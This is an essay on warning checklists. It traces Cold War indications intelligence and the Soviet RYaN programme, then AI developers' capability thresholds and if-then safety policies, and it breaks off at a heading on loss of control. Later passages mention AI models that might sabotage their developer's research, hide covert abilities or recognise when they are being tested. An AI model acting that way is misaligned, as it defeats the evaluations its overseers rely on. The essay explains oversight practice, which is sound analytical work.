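# Warning Checklists for Dangerous AI Developments and the False Alarms They Can Produce

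## What a warning checklist is and where the method comes from

A warning checklist is a list, written in advance, of developments that would suggest a feared event is coming. Intelligence services have kept such lists since the late 1940s to watch for surprise military attack. AI laboratories, research institutes and governments now write similar ones for AI systems and for rivals' AI programmes. The reasoning comes from war, where nobody outside an enemy's leadership can see whether it has decided to attack. But an attack requires visible preparations, such as moving fuel, cancelling soldiers' leave and repositioning units. Analysts therefore list the preparations an enemy would have to make and watch for them.

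Suppose the owner of a small firm fears that her best engineer is about to resign. She lists what people tend to do before they leave, such as taking odd half-days off, updating their online profiles and no longer volunteering for next year's projects. Each entry is an *indicator*, a development named in advance that would suggest the feared event is near or in preparation. When the engineer takes a half-day off on Tuesday, that is an *indication*, an observed instance of an indicator. She may also decide in advance to offer him a raise the day he asks for a copy of his contract. That request is then a *tripwire*, an indicator tied in advance to a required response. If he only went to the dentist on Tuesday and has no plans to leave, but she concludes that he is leaving, she has raised a *false alarm*, a warning given when the event is neither near nor in preparation. If he is leaving and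 she fails to notice the signs or dismisses them, that is a *missed alarm*. Reacting less readily would give her fewer false alarms but more missed ones, unless she also found better signs.

In AI, the feared event is often *takeoff*, a rapid rise in AI capability. Most people who use the word expect it to come from AI doing AI research. Another feared event is *loss of control*, when people can no longer constrain or correct an AI system.

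### From check lists to the National Indications Center

The distinction between indicators and indications comes from American intelligence officers, who complained that their colleagues kept blurring it. In *The Monitoring of War Indicators* (1959), Patton defined an indicator as a major action that the Soviets *must* take before they are ready for war. Grabo (1972) used a looser definition in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, a step the enemy "should or may take". Her book was a classified textbook, written after two decades as an analyst in the field. The absence of a step is reassuring if the enemy must take it and analysts would see it, but means little if the enemy merely may take it, so a list based on the looser definition is much better at raising worry than at lowering it.

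The first warning checklists grew out of the scare that followed the Communist coup in Prague in February 1948, when British and American analysts looked for signs that the Red Army was about to seize Berlin. The British gave Washington their check list for judging Soviet intentions in East Germany. American officials apparently expanded it to 112 indicators (Sayle, 2025, *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*), and London's Joint Intelligence Committee then cut the American version to 81. By late 1949 the committee coordinating the American agencies wanted two "Check List officers" from each agency. The CIA director soon objected to the name "Check List Group" because it suggested mere filing, and preferred "Watch Committee". The State Department wanted officials to compare and argue over the items together, and worried that an approved list of indicators would lead to "a mechanical handling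 of the watching process".

Officials were still negotiating the interagency committee's charter when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Grabo recalls that two small indications groups had been gravely concerned that spring, but their reports circulated so narrowly that policy makers probably never saw them. By 15 November the committee had given substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention. Commanders kept advancing towards the Chinese border without preparing defences, and the Chinese offensive struck later that month. Grabo concluded that a warning is useless unless it convinces someone who can act on it.

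The Watch Committee met weekly, and in 1954 it gained a permanent staff, the National Indications Center. Patton describes a centre of 25 people with an officer on duty around the clock. Staff screened reports over the weekend, senior officers from the agencies debated them for two or three hours on Wednesday, and a printed report went out on Friday. In an emergency, the committee could send a conclusion to the White House within an hour of being called together. CIA officials also pressed for information about American operations, because analysts who didn't know about them might mistake an adversary's reaction for a threat. The National Security Council agreed in principle to share this information, but analysts did not always get it. By Grabo's account, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, analysts who knew of the Soviet missiles could not find out about American deployments to Florida.

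The Air Force went furthest in mechanising the work. At Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs, staff plugged each indication into a wall board beside its indicator, which changed from yellow to red to black as the plugs accumulated. All indications counted equally. G. G. Crean, the chairman of Canada's Joint Intelligence Committee, visited in March 1954 and was unpersuaded. The board could display a new airfield but hardly a political situation, and staff kept adding plugs without reassessing old ones. Crean reported that the entire board might eventually turn black without a war following, because nothing on it could show what Soviet leaders intended. Sayle found that senior officials in Washington shared these doubts.

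### The list of 123 actions

By the early 1960s, the National Indications Center was using a revised list of 123 kinds of action that a Communist-bloc country might take if it intended to wage war. Ramsey and Boerner describe the list's three parts and give a sample of its entries in *A Study in Indications Methodology*.

| Part of the list | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental strike forces | 28 | Tankers and long-range bombers move to forward bases; crews carry out intensive maintenance at submarine bases |
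| General military activity | 62 | Commanders cancel leave; combat units receive specially controlled weapons; new code systems appear widely |
| Civilian activity | 33 | Soviet scientists cancel visits abroad; authorities build shelters; factories switch to military goods |

Some of these are hard to explain innocently, but others, such as a cancelled scientific visit, happen in any year. The civilian part also had one entry for more belligerent Soviet propaganda and another for a sudden shift to softer propaganda, which might be an attempt to lull the West. Each entry is defensible alone, but with both on the list, a change of tone in either direction could count as a sign of war.

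Ramsey and Boerner studied whether patterns of indicators could distinguish one kind of hostile action from another. They wrote seven hypotheses, ranging from a premeditated surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent, and chose a sample of 28 indicators. Five people experienced in warning rated every indicator against every hypothesis, from +2 for strong support to −2 for strong evidence against. The raters agreed closely on many indicators and hardly at all on others, partly because they had interpreted the hypotheses differently. For the final stage, Ramsey and Boerner kept eight indicators, averaged the ratings, and used a computer to reduce them to two dimensions that held 76% of the information. Limited war and guerrilla war had nearly the same profile, while surprise attack, pre-emptive attack and escalation from a limited war each had a distinct one.

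Ramsey and Boerner were encouraged that the statistics matched their intuitions, but perhaps they should have been less so, because the ratings were also intuitions. The calculation used five people's beliefs about how the Soviet Union would behave and no record of how it had behaved. None of the seven hypotheses described an ordinary month, so the experiment could show that the raters distinguished one kind of trouble from another, but not whether the list would produce false alarms in normal times. Ramsey and Boerner acknowledged other gaps. The raters had judged each indicator in isolation and imagined the state of the world for themselves, and the ratings took no account of how probable each action was or how likely watchers were to detect it.

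### What practitioners expected of a list

The people who used these lists claimed less for them than an outsider might expect. Grabo thought the most useful part might be writing the list, because that made analysts think through, step by step, how a particular country goes to war. Patton saw the list as a guide to what to look for next. Once a few indications seemed to form a pattern, analysts could use the list to work out what else should be appearing and send collectors to look for it. Their warnings could then grow stronger in stages, from general unease, to a statement that certain further steps would mean danger, to a firm conviction that an attack was coming.

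Both also thought some entries deserved far more weight than others. One end of Patton's lists held actions so urgent and expensive that they suggested a state had committed itself to war. Grabo held that an extraordinary build-up of forces was often the best sign of intent, since countries do not usually pay for one unless they expect to use it. A state can cancel a conference at almost no expense, so a cancellation is weaker evidence of intent.

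These lists had considerable limits. Grabo warned that even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a full list, and that collectors will see a smaller fraction still. A mostly blank list is thus poor evidence of safety. Entries also go out of date. Davis observed in *A Watchman for All Seasons* that Soviet bomber flights once counted as abnormal had become more or less routine within several years. Timing was harder to judge than the early lists assumed. Patton had sorted indicators into four stages, from long-range preparation to imminent attack, but some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since early May, and by 1972 most lists had dropped the stages. Forces can also be completely ready before their government has decided whether to act, and checking off more items cannot show what it will decide. Grabo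 wrote that analysts had never arrived at a warning just by checking entries off a list, and repeated the point thirty years later in *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo 2002), the condensed public edition.

Writers on warning disagreed about how suspicious a watcher should be. Patton wanted warning officers to adopt the working hypothesis that the Soviets were seeking an opportune time to attack and would try for maximum surprise, possibly during a period of calm. He wanted military exercises always to be treated as possible rehearsals for an impending attack. He admitted that officers given this job became "enthusiasts, if not zealots", and he relied on joint review by several agencies to stop them raising false alarms. Davis also described the warning analyst as an advocate of the worst case, but one who still had to give policy makers a realistic judgment. Grabo, in her public 1987 monograph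 *Warning Intelligence*, opposed presenting the worst case as a rule, because a service that always did so would lose all credibility. But she did not want analysts to wait for high probabilities either. She thought that a judgment in early December 1941 that Japan had even a 10% chance of attacking Pearl Harbor would probably have been enough to disperse the fleet.

Joint review was Patton's safeguard against false alarms, but it came to look like a source of missed warnings. In the crises Grabo had studied, a minority of analysts had often been closest to the truth, and the search for agreement tended to dilute what they said. By 1975 this complaint had helped to end the Watch Committee. The government replaced it with a Strategic Warning Staff of ten analysts who could put forward their own interpretation. This would avoid the old "least common denominator approach", according to the internal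 memorandum *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975).

### Indicator lists and launch sensors

Indicator lists and radar systems are different instruments, though people call both "early warning". A radar or satellite detects an attack that has already begun. Intelligence officers call this tactical warning, and Ramsey and Boerner expected it to give American forces a few hours at most and probably much less. In the engineer example, the equivalent is the resignation letter arriving on the owner's desk. An indicator list serves strategic warning, which has to come before the launch and depends on inferring an enemy's intentions from its observed actions.

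Sensor warnings and strategic warnings go wrong in different ways. A sensor reading concerns a physical event, so a second sensor or a short wait can usually settle whether it is correct. A strategic warning is a hypothesis that analysts can neither confirm nor refute, as Grabo put it, "until it is too late". A mistaken belief about intentions can therefore last for months while new indications accumulate. Because of this difference, a count of false radar alarms is weak evidence of how often indicator lists mislead analysts.

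Missiles made it harder to use the lists for early warning. According to a 1954 American estimate cited by Sayle, a full-scale Soviet attack would probably come with between thirty days and six months of warning, provided that the Soviets mobilised first. By 1957, according to the same estimate, there might be only a few hours of warning, or none beyond what radar could give. Patton conceded that his colleagues had found no satisfactory indicators for missiles, and Davis thought that preparations for an attack by missiles alone might produce almost none. If the large and costly preparations disappear, list-makers who want early warning have to rely on smaller signs that are easier to explain away.

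AI checklists divide in a similar way, depending on whether they cover a developer's own models or a rival's programme. A developer can repeat tests on its own models, read the logs and compare versions. It can therefore measure a dangerous ability, much as a radar measures an approaching object, but it still has to infer whether a model would use that ability or is concealing it. A company or government watching a rival's programme is much closer to Patton's position. It sees fragments from outside, such as hiring, chip purchases or a sudden silence about research, and has to guess what people who do not want to be watched have achieved and decided. The Cold War record applies directly to watching a rival, but only by partial analogy to testing one's own models.

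During the 1983 war scare, a period of acute East–West tension, Soviet intelligence officers were looking for signs of a Western nuclear attack under RYaN, a KGB programme begun in 1981. Meanwhile, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the command exercise Able Archer 83. The scare is the natural comparison for AI tripwires because it is the best-documented case of a checklist suspected of increasing the fear it was supposed to test, though whether the checklist did so is still disputed.

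## How the Soviet programme RYaN worked

RYaN began as an order, and its long list of indicators came later. On 25 March 1981 Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, told officers at a closed meeting that foreign intelligence must not miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. On 25 May he repeated the instruction at a conference attended by Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and called it the service's main objective. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, published both speeches from the KGB's archive in Ukraine. The speeches support most of what Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, had written in 1991 about the May conference. Gordievsky also reported that Andropov announced a joint operation with the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, under the name RYaN. The May speech contains neither the name nor any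 explicit reference to joint work with the GRU.

The conference dealt with more than nuclear war. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces a set of translated files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry. In those files, a KGB officer summed up the new directive as "allow no surprises" and applied it to terrorism, the economy and public morale as well as missiles.

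### The fear behind the order

In early 1981 the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate used a computer program to estimate that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War, according to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a CIA monograph. The Soviet military position also looked poor. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) gives the most detailed account. It was written by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House on intelligence, which read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials.

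According to the Board, no Soviet long-range bombers were ready for immediate take-off, and only 15–18% of the missile submarines were on patrol or in transit. New radars and satellites were raising the warning time for an attack by American land-based missiles to about half an hour. But NATO planned to base Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983, and the Soviets calculated that these would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. They assumed the missiles had a range of 2,500 km, but the official American figure was 1,800 km, which was too short to reach Moscow.

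Andropov was less certain in private than his instructions suggest. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the East German minister for state security, that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting, but added, "Maybe I am wrong." Whether the United States would attack was therefore an open question, and the programme's designers had little time to work out how to answer it.

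Andropov set up a special institute inside the KGB and, over its protests, told it to have the first requirements ready by November 1981. Some officers in the field thought the haste had produced badly conceived questions. In January 1982 headquarters told the KGB's stations abroad, called residencies, to give RYaN a high priority in their annual plans. Tasks for the United States included watching the National Security Council and the president's airborne command post, tracking money and gold on Wall Street, and tracking the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings, apparently because the KGB expected the rich to move their valuables before a war.

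When Brezhnev died on 10 November 1982, Moscow put the KGB and GRU residencies in at least two Soviet missions on alert until his burial five days later. Officers there had to look for signs of American mobilisation and report frequently. The Advisory Board took this as evidence that Soviet intelligence seriously feared an attack during the change of leadership.

### The assignment for London

The best-known RYaN document is a directive that KGB headquarters sent to the head of its London residency in February 1983. It was marked "strictly personal" and gave him a "permanent operational assignment" to uncover NATO preparations for a nuclear missile attack. The reasoning resembled that of the Western lists. Preparations would begin once Western leaders had made a preliminary decision to attack, and they would need a substantial period before they could launch. The earlier Soviet officers noticed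 the preparations, the longer Moscow would have in what the directive called the "period of anticipation", when it could take "retaliatory measures". The National Security Archive interprets "retaliatory measures" as a pre-emptive strike. The directive also warned that an attack would probably be disguised as manoeuvres or training.

The instructions came with seven immediate and thirteen prospective tasks. By June or September 1983, the residency was to find out where government leaders would go in a war, where the civil defence shelters were, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Two other tasks started at once and required officers to watch the government and counter-intelligence institutions that would have a part in a nuclear war, and to report on them at least every two weeks. Further tasks covered bankers, lines of communication, places that stored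 nuclear weapons and the movements of people who would take part in a nuclear decision.

Several of these tasks make most sense as attempts to record normal peacetime conditions so that officers could recognise a change later. For example, they could not tell whether a blood bank was unusually full without knowing how full it usually was. That part of the method was sound, but the things chosen for measurement varied much more in quality. The National Security Archive judged many of the assigned observations very poor indicators, though it thought that closely watching missile depots, communications and decision-makers might have shown whether an attack was imminent.

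Gordievsky published this document with the historian Christopher Andrew. They reproduced only its first page in facsimile and printed the rest in English translation. It has some independent support. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that some residents abroad had "a few assignments" and reported on them every two weeks, the same interval as in the London directive. But Kryuchkov's description suggests a more modest effort than Gordievsky's, in which every residency in the West, and some elsewhere, received the same orders.

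### The catalogue of 1984

At about the same time, Kryuchkov said that a KGB research institute had filled seven binders with possible indicators. The KGB condensed these into *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which survives in a German copy that East Berlin's foreign intelligence service passed to its signals intelligence colleagues in August 1984. It covers five areas and has three levels of detail. The first level lists broad tasks, such as uncovering a political decision to attack. The second lists the measures an enemy would probably take under each task, such as extraordinary meetings of the National Security Council. The third lists "special indicators" that an observer might see. For those meetings, they include many official cars in the White House parking area, most council members being in Washington at once, and former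 presidents arriving in the city.

A count of the published English translation gives 18 tasks, 57 measures and 197 special indicators.

| Area | Tasks | Measures | Special indicators | Example of a special indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 5 | 16 | 53 | Officials leave receptions and dinners unexpectedly and all at once |
| Military | 3 | 10 | 60 | Two or three missile submarines leave the American base at Holy Loch in Britain |
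| Intelligence services | 2 | 10 | 47 | Western governments refuse large numbers of Soviet visas |
| Civil defence | 5 | 12 | 23 | The largest museums close, perhaps on the pretext of repairs |
| Economic | 3 | 9 | 14 | Mass slaughter of livestock and long-term storage of the meat |

Many of the military entries are specific and would have been alarming on any country's list, such as crews taking nuclear weapons out of storage and distributing them to units, or American bombers taking off on combat patrol with nuclear weapons on board. The political entries rely much more on the daily habits of official Washington, including work on Sundays and cancelled speeches. The most decisive event, the order to launch, appears under both the political and the military headings, but the compilers listed no special indicator under either, so observers had no outward sign of it to look for.

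The catalogue also treats exercises inconsistently. Two entries exclude activity that belongs to NATO's large staff exercises, but another treats an exercise as a possible pretext for keeping troops at increased readiness. An officer who saw busy headquarters during manoeuvres would have had to decide which entry applied, and the catalogue gives no rule for doing so.

KGB officials knew that a list of this kind was second best. In August 1984, Lev Shapkin, Kryuchkov's deputy, told the East Germans that the first aim was to obtain the enemy's plans and learn of a decision to attack, and that officers should turn to the indicators where they could not get such information (Wolf, 1984, *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*). Shapkin also pointed out that about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a surprise attack need not involve all the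 preparations in the catalogue. American analysts had met the same difficulty in the 1950s, when missiles made many of the slow and costly preparations on their own lists unnecessary.

### Who collected the reports and who read them

The KGB set aside 300 positions for RYaN, 50 of them in a new division created in July 1984 inside the information department of foreign intelligence. Fischer, in an essay for Schaefer and colleagues, gave all 300 to the new division, but Wolf's note makes clear that they were spread across the KGB. The division was to have four sections. One, of about 15 people, would keep two officers on duty around the clock. The others would keep the indicators up to date, judge whether events amounted to a crisis, and coordinate the work with the rest of the service. The head of the division also served as secretary to a special commission under Viktor Chebrikov, the KGB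 chairman, which linked RYaN directly to the top of the organisation. Wolf noted that the plans were still tentative.

According to Wolf, the KGB withheld the catalogue from officers abroad for secrecy and to avoid boilerplate in their reports. Selected residents, the officers in charge of residencies, received about five pages of explanation and one or two tasks in each of the five areas, along with rules about what to report immediately and what to include in a monthly report. Their reports went directly to the head of foreign intelligence and, at the same time, to the unit that supervised the residency. Fischer cites Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, who recalled that information from RYaN went into the Politburo's daily briefing books and that the programme took up an inordinate amount of time. Gordievsky called this a "vicious circle", in which headquarters asked for alarming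 information and then became alarmed by what it received.

It is much harder to establish what headquarters did with the reports before they reached the Politburo. Fischer found no sign that either the KGB or the Stasi had ranked the indicators, given them numerical weights, or set a number of matches that would count as a warning. The published files also don't tie any entry to a particular Soviet military response. On this evidence, the catalogue listed indicators rather than tripwires, and people had to decide for themselves how worried to be.

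The Stasi's part in RYaN is better documented, and it began late. East German and Soviet officials discussed the programme in 1982 and 1983 and were still settling basic questions of method in August 1984. Mielke's order for systematic collection, Order 1/85, is dated 15 February 1985. His ministry then set up a situation room, and by the end of January 1986 it had brought in all the units with an assignment. Units sent their most urgent reports to the situation room as an "instant message", preferably after a telephone call. The situation room exchanged reports with Moscow through the KGB's office in East Germany.

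The Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (April 1986) lists 226 of 292 indicators, or 77%, as covered, "though to varying degree". The report doesn't define "covered", but it probably means that the Stasi had a source in a position to notice the sign, not that anyone had seen it.

The average conceals gaps in the areas where an observation would have been most informative. The ministry wanted better coverage of the political and military leadership, and it had no reliable way to monitor America's strategic nuclear forces. A service could have had excellent coverage of hospitals, museums and border crossings and still been unable to tell whether a missile launch was imminent. The report's appendix added dozens of further signs, mostly from border traffic and tourism, and in some cases it treated both an increase and a decrease in the same kind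 of travel as signs.

### A separate computer model

Much of RYaN's reputation comes from a computer model. According to the Advisory Board, the KGB began using the model in 1979, two years before Andropov's speeches. It was meant to measure what Soviet theorists called the "correlation of forces", the combined economic, military and political strength of the two sides. Its database had 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not know what each element was, but understood that they came from factors Soviet specialists considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

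The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and expressed Soviet strength as a share of it.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The declassified report also mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of such a fall, but censors removed the words that would show the claim's source. The Board found no evidence that the model was tied to operational plans, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its results. The Politburo reportedly received monthly reports from the model, but the Board could not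 tell how far they influenced its thinking. The Board suspected that the leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers, would find a number persuasive.

The catalogue was meant to help find out whether an attack was in preparation, while the model tracked relative strength. A score of 45 was therefore a warning only if one assumed that a much stronger United States would be tempted to strike. KGB analysts did assume this, according to a 1988 American intelligence estimate that the Advisory Board quoted. According to the same estimate, the model's results may have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. If so, the model may have made an attack seem more likely before any officer had checked for signs of preparation.

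The model's precise numbers make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, think that the new details about RYaN in the Board's report, including those about the model, probably came from Gordievsky. They also note that the East Germans doubted Soviet computing. In August 1984 Shapkin was still describing plans for technology to transmit and evaluate RYaN reports in real time, and in 1986 the Stasi still listed the use of computers for early warning as something to work out.

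Popular accounts often treat the computer model and the agents' collection effort as one system. Blank's *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* describes a program that combined 40,000 factors, "including 292 'indicators'" from spies, and reported a Soviet score of 45 by 1983. The two are easy to confuse because the Advisory Board called both VRYAN. Jones and colleagues also list agents' indicators among the model's inputs. But the Board's description of the database does not mention them, and it dates the score of 45 to 1984.

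The figure of 292 indicators comes from the Stasi's report of April 1986, two and a half years after Able Archer 83, and refers to an East German catalogue. The Stasi had modelled that catalogue on the KGB's and, by Fischer's account, added targets in West Germany. Even the KGB's shorter catalogue is documented only from 1984. For November 1983, the record contains the February directive, the earlier requirements and Kryuchkov's seven binders. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN*, an East German note dated 7 November 1983, the day Able Archer 83 began, records Kryuchkov saying that work on the problem was continuing but that there were no central decisions yet. An argument that RYaN raised the danger that month can therefore rest only on those earlier instructions, not on the 292 indicators or on systematic East German collection.

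### What the surviving files can show

For more than twenty years most readers knew RYaN from the shorter list that Gordievsky published, which included entries on blood banks and clergymen. Nate Jones, writing in the collection by Schaefer and colleagues, thought the full catalogue made the programme look "more rational and effective" than its reputation. He pointed out that Soviet watchers had learned of the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war, and that the CIA had worked on its own indicator list for its station chiefs. He has a good case about the list's content, because many entries correspond to steps NATO would have taken before using nuclear weapons and show a detailed knowledge of its alert procedures.

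Fischer was less impressed, and in the same collection he called the framework anachronistic, better suited to an age when states needed weeks to mobilise. Some entries, such as the slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Warsaw Pact would have prepared for war. Both men can be right, because a list may contain sensible items and still fail if its users cannot observe them. The Stasi's own figures suggest that the East Germans, at least, had this problem.

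RYaN also outlasted the tension that had produced it. Twenty of the KGB's monthly summaries survive, from August 1986 to April 1989, and they report on missile bases and NATO exercises. In the summary covering Able Archer 87, the KGB wrote that NATO had "simulated" the change from peace to war, which suggests that it understood the event as an exercise. In September 1987 a summary of indicators for a sudden nuclear attack included news of the plan to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, later dismissed the programme as "window dressing" that amounted to regular reports that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. The reporting had evidently become routine by the late 1980s, but these summaries are weak evidence of how officers wrote in 1983, when relations were far worse.

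The reports that would settle the matter are unavailable. No RYaN summary from November 1983 has come to light, and most of the published Stasi papers do not deal with Able Archer 83. East German foreign intelligence destroyed most of its files just before German unification, and Russia has released no comparable set. Gordievsky remembered an urgent telegram, sent to residencies on 8 or 9 November 1983, that reported an alert at American bases and implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. There was no such alert, and nobody has published the telegram's text.

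## What AI tripwire lists contain and what they trigger

RYaN's catalogue listed signs of an attack but, as far as is known, did not tie them to responses. Since 2023, several AI developers have published policies that tie safeguards to a named dangerous ability, making that ability a tripwire. Researchers and a former official have since proposed broader lists, closer to the ones intelligence services used, but these mostly don't specify what to do when a sign appears.

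### The if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the common form of these policies in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. An *if-then commitment* is a promise that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections will be in place. If they are not ready, the developer delays the model's release or even its further development. The level of ability that triggers the promise is a *capability threshold*.

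Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. If the model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, because anyone who obtains them may be able to undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep a copy.

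Part of the appeal was political, because people who expected such models soon would get protections soon, while people who thought them decades away would expect to pay for little beyond testing. By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks along these lines, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write similar ones.

A tripwire depends on tests that can detect the ability it describes. Ideally, researchers would ask two groups of people without relevant training to build and release a weapon, one with the model's help and one without, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can instead have volunteers attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, or record a human expert helping novices and turn the transcripts into test questions. In 2024, developers mostly used a cheaper method, testing the model's knowledge of chemistry and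 biology.

Answering such questions is easier than guiding someone through making a weapon, so a model that fails is probably not dangerous, though one that passes may still be harmless. A well-chosen easy test is therefore like Patton's indicators, the steps that an enemy *must* take before a war. A failure is reassuring only if testers have drawn out the model's best performance, because bad prompting or too few tools can also make a model fail. A model may also pass because it has memorised similar questions.

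### Margins below the threshold

A developer that waits for proof of the dangerous ability may already have a dangerous model and no safeguards by the time the proof arrives. Karnofsky therefore proposed a buffer, so that the "then" part applies once tests suggest that the ability is near. A wide buffer makes a missed alarm less likely, but it also imposes burdensome safeguards on models that are still some way from being dangerous.

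The width of the buffer is hard to measure. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for a sixfold margin in model scale. In the policy's update history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that by October 2024 it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin. No technique could predict it with confidence, so staff relied on observation and rough forecasts. The company thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It also reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

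By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold that then applied to AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but found its assessments more subjective than it would have liked. It still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage Anthropic's work, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Responding as though a threshold has been crossed when this is in doubt is sensible if the response places little burden on the developer. It is much harder to do when the response is a pause, which could lose the developer its position in the market.

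### What developers measure and who decides

In 2024 OpenAI graded its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. It could release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. Google DeepMind defined "Critical Capability Levels" and a range of protections, but left the choice of protections for each level to be made case by case. If a model reached a level too early, the company would put it on hold or take further measures, such as more precise early-warning tests. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

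Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and is voluntary. It has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What would cross it | Anthropic's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Maintain or improve its filters, access controls and security |
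| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A model replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policy makers on the likeliest threats |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on a model that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic effects later | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk |
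| Automated research | A model replaces large, top-tier research teams or dramatically speeds up their work | Research stronger security, log all critical AI development, test models' behaviour and seek outside review |

"Misaligned" here means a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The threshold for high-stakes settings depends on both what a model can do and how people use it, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access.

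For now, Anthropic tests the research threshold only in AI research itself, and it can be met in two ways. The first is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The second is met if AI progress doubles in speed, with automated research plausibly a major cause. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. For example, if developers normally tripled both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, they would make a ninefold gain annually, and doubling the pace would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.

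Under the policy, Anthropic need only "observe or expect" this doubling, so a forecast can meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 based on expected progress.

These are the policy's most precise numbers. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives examples of a well-funded team's budget and of how many specialists have the necessary skill, but it sets no score that a model must reach. Elsewhere it relies on words such as "significantly" and "plausible". It concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that companies may differ widely about what counts as a good assessment. Even the doubling rule requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe once AI is helping.

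People have to fill these gaps with judgement. Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that the company's models add little to the danger from other companies' systems. At least 200 employees see the full text.

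The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, the first being that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Among the limitations, it lists that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that it thinks has crossed the research threshold. Whether a review is compulsory therefore depends on the company's own judgement, although the Trust can also ask for one at any time. METR, an independent evaluator with access to unpublished data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. The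 two findings are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come while the danger is still low.

Anthropic has also weakened the link between its thresholds and a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, found that the February 2026 rewrite dropped the commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protections. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace. It now promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would end the delay once it had made a strong case for safety or no longer believed it had a significant lead.

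Anthropic can still stop for other reasons. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Under a voluntary policy, whether a developer holds a model back depends mostly on its willingness to do so.

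### A list for loss of control

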